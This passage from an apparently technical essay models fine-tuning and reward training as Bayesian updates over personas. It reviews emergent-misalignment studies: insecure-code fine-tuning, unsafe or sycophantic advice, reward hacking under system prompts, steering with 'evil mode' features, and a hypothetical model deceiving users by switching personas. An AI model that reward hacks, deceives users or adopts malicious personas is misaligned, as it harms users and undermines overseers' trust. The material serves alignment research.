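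A real network has no separate logit for each character, and optimizers such as Adam enlarge small gradients, so the figure of 2,000 does not apply to real training. However, the calculation shows that lowering the loss and applying Bayes' rule can favour different characters for a long time, even in a mixture built to suit the theory.

### Repeated passes, learning rate and order

Training algorithms treat each pass over a dataset as new evidence, whereas a Bayesian would learn nothing new from rereading it. When every example is identical, as in the code case, $k$ passes of expectation-maximization over a batch have the same effect as applying Bayes' rule to $k$ examples, regardless of batch size. The effective amount of evidence in a dataset then depends on how the developer feeds it to the algorithm.

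With enough passes over the training data, the mixture weights settle on the values that make the data most probable, and the prior no longer matters unless it gave a character zero weight. In this kind of fine-tuning, the prior still affects the result only because training stops early. The learning rate and the number of steps together determine how far the model moves from the prior, much as the discounts on evidence do in the models of prompting.

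The order of training examples also matters, because later ones count for more. Suppose characters A and B are equally probable, and one example is nine times as likely under A while another is nine times as likely under B. Updating by Bayes' rule leaves both characters at 50% in either order. A learner that moves each mixture weight only halfway towards the posterior after each example ends with A at 45% if the example favouring A comes first, and at 55% if it comes second. Developers fine-tune after pretraining, often without mixing in pretraining text, so a few thousand new documents can outweigh a very large number of old ones.

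### When training changes the characters

So far only the mixture weights could change. If the characters have adjustable parameters $\phi$ too, the same log-likelihood also has a gradient with respect to them:

$$\nabla_\phi\log\sum_c w_c\,p_c(y\mid x)=\sum_c r_c\,\nabla_\phi\log p_c(y\mid x).$$

Training changes each character in proportion to its posterior probability. After the first insecure reply, 96% of this change goes to making the careless programmer more likely to write such code, and only 2% goes to the malicious character. Once the careless programmer writes insecure code with probability 0.9, such code no longer favours the malicious character. Changing a common character can therefore prevent the training data from making a rare one probable.

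In Arora and colleagues' experiments on synthetic text, modest fine-tuning mainly changed the fitted prior, while heavy fine-tuning also damaged what the network had learned about each source. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction for characters. Fine-tuning may shift the Assistant towards a darker type and leave the model's other personas intact, or it may make the personas themselves poorer and less distinct. The study had models role-play diverse personas and answer questionnaires before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on harmful data, and after harmless fine-tuning. It concludes that emergent misalignment involves both changes. A Bayesian update over a fixed list of personas can represent the Assistant's shift but not the deterioration of the personas themselves.

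### Reward training has a Bayesian optimum

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner link to Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin by noting that if a developer maximizes only reward, the best model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or on several if there is a tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward function.

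Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for a text and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting it into $J$ gives

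$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and the evidence being that the text is good by the standard of the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

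Supervised fine-tuning on example replies has no penalty for diverging from the prior. Korbak and colleagues note that it minimizes divergence from the training data, so its exact optimum matches the dataset and discards the prior.

The result becomes more informative when the original model is a mixture of characters, $\pi_0=\sum_c w_cp_c$. The optimum then splits into two factors for each character:

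$$\pi^*(x)=\sum_c\underbrace{\frac{w_cZ_c}{Z}}_{\text{new weight}}\;\underbrace{\frac{p_c(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z_c}}_{\text{new character}},\qquad Z_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_c}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big].$$

Even the exact Bayesian optimum changes the characters as well as their probabilities. Suppose a helpful character and a rude one each start with a probability of 50%. The helpful character gets a reward of 1 for 90% of its replies and the rude one for 20%, and all other replies get 0.

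| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of the helpful character | Rewarded replies, helpful character | Rewarded replies, rude character |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

As the penalty weakens, the probability of the helpful character approaches a limit of 82%, because the rude character can also produce rewarded replies. The rest of the improvement comes from changes in what each character writes. At $\beta=0.1$, the new character probabilities alone would bring the share of rewarded replies to 77%, but the optimum reaches almost 100%.

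Korbak and colleagues say that their account is preliminary. A network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, in which case training only finds an approximation to it. The account also does not explain why, in one set of experiments, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit. Stopping early does not guarantee that the model has reached the optimum, so the exact correspondence with Bayes' rule may not hold for models trained that way.

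### Emergent misalignment as a test case

The persona selection model's best-known success is with emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 Python requests paired with replies that contained security holes. In an example that Marks posted, the user wants to finish a telehealth app that stores insurance details. The reply fills in one line, which loads the uploaded data with a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

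The models then answered unrelated questions. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a standard way to score such answers, in which a judge model rates each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected and in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% rate is the fairer estimate because nobody chose the registered questions for their results. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

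Later datasets produced higher rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training domains, with eight answers per prompt. The model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The most informative result comes from a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. Models fine-tuned on these pairs showed little of the broad misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it. Marks and colleagues report the same effect from inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts.

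Bayes' rule predicts this from the conditional likelihood $p(y\mid x,c)$. If the user asks for insecure code, careful, careless and malicious programmers may each supply it with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of malice stays at its prior of 0.1% after any number of examples. A theory in which insecure code directly damages a model's safety training does not easily explain this result, because the code is the same in both versions.

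One possible explanation that doesn't involve characters is that code the user has requested is easier to predict, so the loss starts lower and the network's weights change less. Researchers could check this by comparing the initial loss on the two datasets. Loss alone would not explain another result that Marks and colleagues cite, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states. That dataset is harmless, and the model's answers changed in the direction one would expect from a character who uses such names.

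### How much malice does insecure code imply?

The LessWrong reader who thought the theory could have explained the opposite result made the case in more detail in a reply to Marks. Many untrained developers write code that is open to SQL injection (input that an attacker can turn into a database command), and others give every user full access to a file to make an error message go away. Competent attackers are rare. If fine-tuning had left a model harmless 99% of the time, the reader argued, supporters would have counted this as a success for the theory.

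Marks replied that, by his estimate, about a sixth of the examples make the unprompted change to file access that the reader had mentioned, and that the model fills in only a few lines, which always contain a vulnerability. He thought it implausible that this behaviour is associated more with good intentions than with malice or sarcasm. He also said that, given the code, malice is more probable than not, which is more than his argument requires. To predict that fine-tuning makes the model behave more maliciously, he only needs the code to be more likely from a malicious author than from the average author.

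With the three programmers, the result depends heavily on the likelihood for careless authors. The second column below uses the value from the earlier example, and the third raises it to 0.9, the same as for malicious authors.

| Insecure replies | Probability of malice if careless authors write such code with probability 0.2 | Probability of malice if they write it with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
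| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5% |

In the third column, the probability of malice rises fivefold because the code rules out careful authors. It then stays constant, so Marks and the reader would both be right.

Over thousands of examples, however, the reader's position becomes hard to defend within the model. If careless authors write the code with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, malice reaches even odds after about 470 independent examples. For malice to stay below even odds after 6,000, the two likelihoods would have to differ by less than 0.08 percentage points. With that many examples, the base rate hardly matters, and the outcome depends on tiny differences in likelihood that nobody has measured.

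The theory therefore makes a definite prediction only after someone estimates the likelihoods independently. One could ask a base model to continue profiles of malicious and careless programmers, measure how often each type writes such code, and publish the prediction before fine-tuning. Marks pointed to the bird names as a clearer case, since archaic names are surely more common among 19th-century writers. The reader conceded that this result is harder to explain away.

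### Near-certainty and partial rates

If one author wrote all 6,000 examples, and each is even 1% more likely to come from a malicious author than a benign one, the posterior probability that the author is malicious is indistinguishable from 100%. But the observed rates of misaligned answers range from 6% to about 35%. These figures can be reconciled in several ways, which lead to different predictions.

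A malicious character need not give a malicious answer every time. The observed rate is the probability of the character multiplied by the probability that it answers the question maliciously, so a posterior probability of 1 on a malicious character is compatible with a 20% rate. The gap between the selected and the registered questions is consistent with this, because some questions give a malicious character more opportunity to show malice. But without an estimate of how often malicious characters give malicious answers, this explanation can fit any rate.

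Alternatively, fine-tuning may move the probability of malice only part of the way, as in the gradient calculation, so that each conversation gets a malicious speaker with some probability. Researchers could distinguish this from a malicious character who answers badly only some of the time by asking two questions in one conversation. If 20% of conversations have a speaker who always answers badly, both answers will be bad in 20% of conversations, compared with only 4% if each answer has an independent 20% chance of being bad. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona is, or whether it fully explains the model's behaviour.

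*Correct, Don't Delete* offers another test by changing the composition of the training data. It started from harmful medical advice and either deleted a quarter of the examples or rewrote a quarter as good advice. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewriting lowered the misalignment rate by 9.0 points. Deleting lowered it by 1.7 points, with an interval from a 5.4-point fall to a 2.0-point rise. Under Bayes' rule, deletion has little effect because thousands of bad examples remain, while rewriting adds evidence against a harmful character.

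But a single-author model does not predict a gradual decline. Suppose a malicious adviser gives bad advice 90% of the time and a careless one 20%. Each bad example adds 1.5 nats of evidence for malice and each good one subtracts 2.1, so the probability of malice stays near 1 until good examples make up 42% of the data, then falls sharply. If each example can have a different author, as in expectation-maximization, the best-fitting share of malicious authors is 100% with no good examples and 79% when a quarter of the examples are good. This model fits the gradual decline better, but it drops the assumption that the network infers one Assistant.

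*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. This favours the view that the model infers a general character from the data. Bad medical advice could come from an adviser who knows nothing about medicine, but bad advice on medicine, money and sport is harder to explain by ignorance of a single field. If the bad examples had only taught separate habits, spreading them out should have weakened each habit without creating a general one.

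### Behaviour without prior support

Like Bayes' rule, a gradient step on the logits cannot raise the probability of a character whose prior is zero. The tool syntax that Claude learned in post-training is an example, since every human author in the pretraining data would have given it a probability of practically zero. Marks and colleagues accommodate this by letting the Assistant acquire a skill, which mathematically means changing a character rather than choosing among existing ones.

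How much post-training adds is uncertain. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, and another in which small models trained on chess puzzles appeared to acquire abilities from scratch. Developers can also supply the missing prior before post-training. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data and found that the finished assistants shifted in the same direction. This is fairly direct evidence that a prior over characters influences the result of post-training.

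The forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of present and future AI behaviour. One of its concerns is that pretraining data contain no real superintelligence with good values for training to select. A reply objects that developers can still shape a model's values in advance, and that those values could stay continuous as the model becomes more capable. The disagreement depends on whether a network can combine "good values" and "superintelligence" as separate traits, which Bayes' rule cannot settle. The combination has a prior probability if traits are separate variables, but not if each hypothesis is a whole character.

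Strong reinforcement learning raises the same problem. A network's output layer gives every text a positive probability, so reward can in principle make any text likely. Under the formula of Korbak and colleagues, a text with an initial probability of $e^{-50}$ becomes as likely as an ordinary text of probability $e^{-10}$ if its reward is higher by $40\beta$. But a training run learns only from the texts it samples, and it would almost certainly never sample this one by chance. It could reach this text only through intermediate texts that earn some reward, and the characters change along the way.

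*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection, because a model becomes more careful or deferential when developers reward those traits. It claims that the persona frame breaks completely under strong training, and asks where the transition lies and how to measure it. The two-factor formula partly answers this. Even weak reward changes both the characters' probabilities and the characters themselves, so no stage is purely selective. As the penalty weakens, selection reaches its limit and almost all further improvement comes from changing the characters.

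A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues took a similar view, based on the *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast of AI development. In that scenario, heavy training on long tasks gradually distorts the model's helpful identity rather than replacing it with a different one. For example, the concept of honesty might stretch until it no longer interferes with completing a task. Marks asked whether this meant that something descended from the Assistant would remain but would resemble no persona in the pretraining data, much as a bat's wing and a whale's flipper descend from the same ancestral forelimb. The commenter agreed.

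Marks and colleagues expect much more post-training to give a network more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression, not a measurement. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, the company's summary of the post, also leaves open whether post-training gives a system goals beyond plausible text generation.

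They also describe a case in which a model learns when to switch personas, which is neither selection of one persona nor distortion. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies. It could also play Alice on every other topic and switch to Bob for this one, so that the system deceives its users although no character in it lies. In a mixture, the weights would then depend on the prompt, $w_c(x)$, and training would have taught the network a rule for choosing characters. A single posterior over Assistants cannot express such a rule. Questions about the Olympics alone would not distinguish the two possibilities, but asking about other events between 2020 and 2025 in the same conversation might, because Bob would not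 know about those either.

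## Measurements of how a fine-tuned persona spreads to new situations

A single posterior over Assistants applies to every conversation, so if fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a reckless adviser more probable, the same adviser should appear when a user asks how to rewire a lamp. Several studies measured how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads, and their results can be compared with what a change in a persona's prior would produce.

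### Forecasting one domain from another

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* covers two personas. One gives unsafe advice, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The other is sycophantic and agrees with any false belief the user states. The study fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one persona's replies in one domain, such as medicine. A judge model then counted how often the persona appeared in that domain and in others, such as home repairs or cooking. The study repeated this with many learning rates, dataset sizes and other settings, and the persona's rate in the training domain reached up to 98%.

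The study compares rates after a probit transformation. The probit of a rate $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 2.3% becomes about −2. Two domains have a probit-linear relationship if

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice in the other domain 31% of the time. At 98% in medicine, the other rate would be 77%.

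To test how well the line predicts, the study fitted it for each pair of domains to four of the five models, then used it to predict the left-out model's rates in the second domain from its rates in the first. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the left-out model's average, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Leaving out a whole family of models, so that neither Qwen model was used to predict the other, lowered these figures only slightly.

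Seven of the 50 forecasts for unsafe advice had a negative $R^2$. The worst one the study describes, with an $R^2$ of −6.81, was for the cooking advice of OLMo-3 7B after training on extreme-sports advice. Its error was 14 points, not much above the typical error, but large compared with the small variation in the model's cooking rates.

To make these forecasts, somebody has to fine-tune the new model, measure its rate in the training domain, and already have a line for that pair of domains from other models. A developer therefore cannot use the line to predict from the dataset alone whether a persona will spread. Such lines are also not specific to personas. Earlier work found the same kind of line for the accuracy of classifiers, and the study found it again in a model fine-tuned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested on other kinds of text.

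The rates depend heavily on how replies are judged. Of 547,156 replies about medicine and DIY, 25.4% were rated "unsafe" under the study's own instructions, while only 4.3% counted as misaligned under the standard scoring for emergent misalignment. The slope changed much less. For models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, it was between 0.56 and 0.70 under three ways of judging.

### The slope that a change of prior predicts

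The following derivation and its comparison with the measured slopes are original working, not results of the study. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the unsafe adviser before the user asks anything, and let $e_d$ be the evidence that a typical question in domain $d$ supplies for or against this adviser. Suppose that the adviser always gives unsafe advice and the alternative never does. The log-odds of an unsafe reply are then

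$$L_d=\theta+e_d.$$

If fine-tuning changes only $\theta$, it shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every domain, just as a steering vector does in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Subtracting the equation for one domain from the equation for another gives

$$L_{\text{out}}=L_{\text{in}}+(e_{\text{out}}-e_{\text{in}}).$$

If fine-tuning shifts the log-odds of a behavior by the same amount in every domain, plotting the log-odds after fine-tuning against those before gives a straight line with a slope of one. For example, if fine-tuning raises the rate of unsafe medical advice from 5% to 90%, a shift of 5.1 nats, the same shift should raise the rate in a domain that started at 1% to 63%.

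The measured slopes use the probit scale, but that alone doesn't explain a slope far below one over a wide range of rates. If the log-odds in the other domain are always 2 nats lower than in the training domain, and the training-domain rate runs from 1% to 98%, the straight line between the two ends has a probit slope of 0.94. If the training-domain rate runs only from 1% to 50%, the slope falls to 0.78, because the 2-nat gap is smaller on the probit scale when rates are low. The probit gap is about 0.67 when the training-domain rate is 1% and 1.18 when it is 50%.

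The table gives some of the reported probit slopes. The ranges in the first row come from the three ways of judging.

| Persona, training domain → test domain | Models | All layers trained | First three layers | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, medicine → DIY | All five | 0.56–0.70 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Unsafe, medicine → sports | OLMo-3 7B | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Unsafe, medicine → cybersecurity | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
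| Unsafe, sports → medicine | OLMo-3 7B | 0.16 | – | – |
| Unsafe, sports → medicine | The other four | 0.39–0.66 | – | – |
| Sycophantic, legal advice → other advice | All five | – | about 1 | about 1 |

The sycophancy results match the prediction. The points lie close to the line with a slope of one, where both domains have the same rate, so the questions in each domain supply about the same evidence. But a model that had only learned the rule "agree with the user" would produce the same line. For unsafe advice, most slopes are well below one.

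That alone does not refute a pure change of prior, because the derivation assumed that the ordinary Assistant never gives advice the judge would call unsafe. As an invented example, suppose the Assistant gives unsafe advice on 15% of DIY questions and the unsafe adviser does so on 97%. Suppose also that the adviser is equally probable in both domains and that medical replies reveal the character perfectly, so the medical rate $p_{\text{in}}$ equals the adviser's probability. The DIY rate is then $0.15+0.82\,p_{\text{in}}$. Across nine medical rates from 1% to 98%, a fitted probit line has a slope of 0.67 and an $R^2$ of 0.98. Two fixed characters and one changing probability can therefore produce both a shallow slope and an excellent fit.

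A better test, which doesn't depend on the choice of scale, is to compare copies of a model that were fine-tuned differently but give unsafe medical advice at the same rate. If fine-tuning changes only the probability of one character, these copies must also give unsafe DIY advice at the same rate, because the rate of unsafe medical advice determines the character's probability, which determines the rate in every other domain.

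Changes in weight decay and in the rank of LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank updates, roughly meet this condition, since the slopes for one Qwen model differed by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers does not meet it. The study paired 302 runs that updated the first three layers with 302 that updated the last three, matching the model, most settings, and the rate in the training domain to within two points. Over all 1,450 comparisons, the median difference in the other domains was 2 points. But where both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, the last-layer run had a lower rate in the other domains in 94% of comparisons, by a median of 28 points. Most of the pairs come from one model, Qwen2.5 14B, and comparisons from the same pair of runs are not independent, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with one shared probability.

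Late layers are close to the output, so training them may teach a habit for medical questions without changing what earlier layers represent about the speaker. The study also tested whether particular layers hold features that support broad transfer, by adding a vector for unsafe advice to one layer at a time. The vector worked best in the middle layers, and the slope did not change steadily with depth. The layers where a persona is easiest to elicit therefore do not explain why the effects of training early layers spread further. Slopes also decreased with depth in the Wikipedia test, so the cause may be a general property of fine-tuning.

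### A default persona and local ones

A behaviour can also spread from one system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked why a behaviour learned under one system prompt sometimes appears under all of them and sometimes stays where it was learned. They propose that all contexts share a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, and that each system prompt adds a local persona. In their model, fine-tuning under a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, while fine-tuning under a distant prompt changes the local persona, so it does not.

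The motivating example is consistent with a simple change of prior. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, then tested it with two opposing prompts.

| System prompt | Accepts harmful requests before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100.0% |

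The training and the prompt both affect the result, as they would if training changed the prior and the prompt supplied evidence. But a pure change of prior would always spread. If a behaviour starts at about the same rate under every prompt, an equal shift in log-odds leaves the rates equal. Zhao and colleagues measure departures from this with a quantity they call narrowness:

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}})=B(s_{\text{tr}})-\text{average of }B(s)\text{ over the other prompts }s.$$

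Here $B(s)$ is the rate of the behaviour under prompt $s$ after training under $s_{\text{tr}}$, and the average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A model that shows the behaviour 70% of the time under its training prompt and 10% of the time under other prompts has a narrowness of 60 points. A narrowness near zero means broad spread only if the model has learned the behaviour.

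Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, using two base architectures, 15 system prompts and four behaviours. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong solutions, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The goblin behaviour comes from a case OpenAI described, in which a habit rewarded under a "nerdy" persona spread to other personas.

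Before each training run, one study measured how far the training prompt moved the model from its default state. The measure was the cosine distance between the model's average last-token activations on 10,000 web texts with the prompt and without it. Distance correlated positively with narrowness, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B, so it explains roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama.

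These predictions are directional. Zhao and colleagues state that the distance ranks training prompts by narrowness but does not give a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread. Predicting the amount of spread would require a formula for how the share of each update that goes to the default persona depends on distance, which their model does not include.

They also changed the distance to see whether narrowness would change too. They first fine-tuned a model under one system prompt to reproduce the replies it would give to 8,000 web texts without that prompt. In the second stage, they trained the behaviour under the same prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. For reward hacking, it fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points under a "Playful Mentor" prompt and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a "Competitor" prompt. The next table gives the results for Playful Mentor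 when the first stage used other targets. The last row is a control in which the first stage involved two unrelated prompts.

| First stage | Distance from the default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Match "Amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
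| Match "Angel" | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Match "Competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Unrelated prompts | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default removed 94% of the distance and almost all the narrowness of reward hacking, but the goblins still appeared mostly in the contexts where the model had learned them. The control hardly changed the distance, but it lowered the narrowness of sycophancy by 9 points and raised that of reward hacking by 7.5, so differences of that size between the other rows are weak evidence. Matching the default had a larger effect than this on sycophancy and reward hacking.

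The experiment is good evidence that closeness to the default affects how far a behaviour spreads, but the result does not need a hierarchy of personas to explain it. A model that has learned to answer under the Playful Mentor prompt as if the prompt were absent will respond to later training under that prompt much as it would to training without a prompt. The same would be true of any learner that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The hierarchy implies more specifically that distance from the default matters more than distance between the training prompt and the test prompt. Comparing how well the two distances predict the spread to each test prompt would test this.

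The last experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently under different prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained models to reward hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty on any change in their replies under the default prompt. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B's reward hacking rate rose from 69% to 74% under the training prompt, while its average rate under the other prompts fell from 70% to 11%. A single prior over Assistants cannot represent this result. The probabilities of the characters have to depend on the prompt, as they would in a model that learns when to switch characters.

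The same penalty worked differently in reinforcement learning, where the model had to discover the hack without demonstrations. Ordinary training produced hacking in 42% to 55% of replies, depending on the prompt, and the penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the model from trying the hack often enough for rewards to reinforce it.

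A comparison experiment used inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt during training asked for hacking. Since a requested hack is no evidence about the Assistant's character, hacking should not spread, but it still occurred in 23% to 45% of replies under the test prompts, with large differences between runs. Either the request only partly explained away the hacking in this setting, or the model learned a habit as well as a fact about the Assistant.

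### Looking for the persona before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only raises the probability of an existing character, the model should already contain something corresponding to that character before fine-tuning. Researchers have looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are often active on recognisable content, such as sarcasm or medical terms.

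Wang and colleagues used this method on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with this feature could increase or reduce emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice from the same domain, and looked for features that were more active after the harmful training. These included features for requests to remove a model's restrictions, for manipulation and for sarcasm. Features for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant became weaker.

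Researchers picked 126 of the features that changed most, choosing those whose descriptions seemed relevant, and added each one to a model that had received no harmful training. About 20% of them produced misaligned answers, while randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to switch a chatbot into an "evil" mode. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. Subtracting the features that caused misalignment from a misaligned model, or adding back some of the weakened safety features, often reduced its misalignment to a few per cent.

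These results fit the idea that the persona existed before fine-tuning, with some reservations. How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict its effect under steering, and the feature that changed most was not the one most responsible for misalignment. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B also produced different kinds of misalignment, including grandiose speeches about ruling the world and rigid rules about gender. They look more like several characters, or separate themes that a model can combine, than one malicious character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* raised the related question of how coherent the new persona is.

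To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the texts that activated them most. The companies behind these models have not published their training data, so the researchers used an open corpus that is probably similar. Many of the top texts described villains, domination or abuse, often on fan pages and opinion blogs. Fine-tuning on a feature's top thousand documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases.

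Yet training on such documents did not make the models misaligned. When the researchers reformatted the texts as answers to matching questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents gave a misalignment rate of up to 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents produced less misalignment at the same settings, so both the topic and the format mattered.

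Bayes' rule suggests one reason, although Vetter and colleagues do not put it this way. A web page about a villain is usually written by a fan, so it is weak evidence that its author is malicious. When an assistant answers a question as a villain would, that is much stronger evidence that the assistant is malicious. On this reading, a feature can become more active because the text is about villainy, without any change in who is speaking. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, but they cannot rule out that the human texts failed only because they did not resemble normal chatbot replies.

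### Removing and adding a persona subspace

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for the persona in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because only the description of the speaker changed, the difference between the activations reflects how the model represented the speaker. The study did this in four domains, including medicine and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each.

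The directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. They were mostly distinct from the directions for writing style, which contained about 18% of them. The study saved these directions before running two tests:

1. It fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while deleting the persona directions from the activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions left the rate at 27.5%.
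2. It added the directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%, while a random vector produced none.

Together, these results are the most direct evidence that the broad change depends on something the model already represents. If harmful training instead damaged many unrelated parts of the network, we would not expect a handful of directions, chosen in advance, to both prevent the change and produce it.

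In the first test, the model with the directions deleted also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for the narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. Giving reckless medical advice may be part of being a reckless adviser, in which case a persona account would predict this result. But the deletion may also have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, and the study did not test which explanation is right. Deleting the directions after training, when the model was already misaligned, removed only 36% of the misaligned answers. Other parts of the network may also carry the behaviour, or deletion may be a weaker intervention at that stage, and the measurement does not distinguish these explanations.

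The study also measured the first step of training. It compared ordinary insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, and calculated how much a first update on each would favour misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Bayes' rule predicts that the ordinary version would favour them more, and it did for 69% of groups of related questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and an update on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers more than either version did. After several hundred steps, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the teaching versions 4.5% to 8.0%. This model's behaviour therefore did not show the contrast that makes the original experiment good evidence for a persona account.

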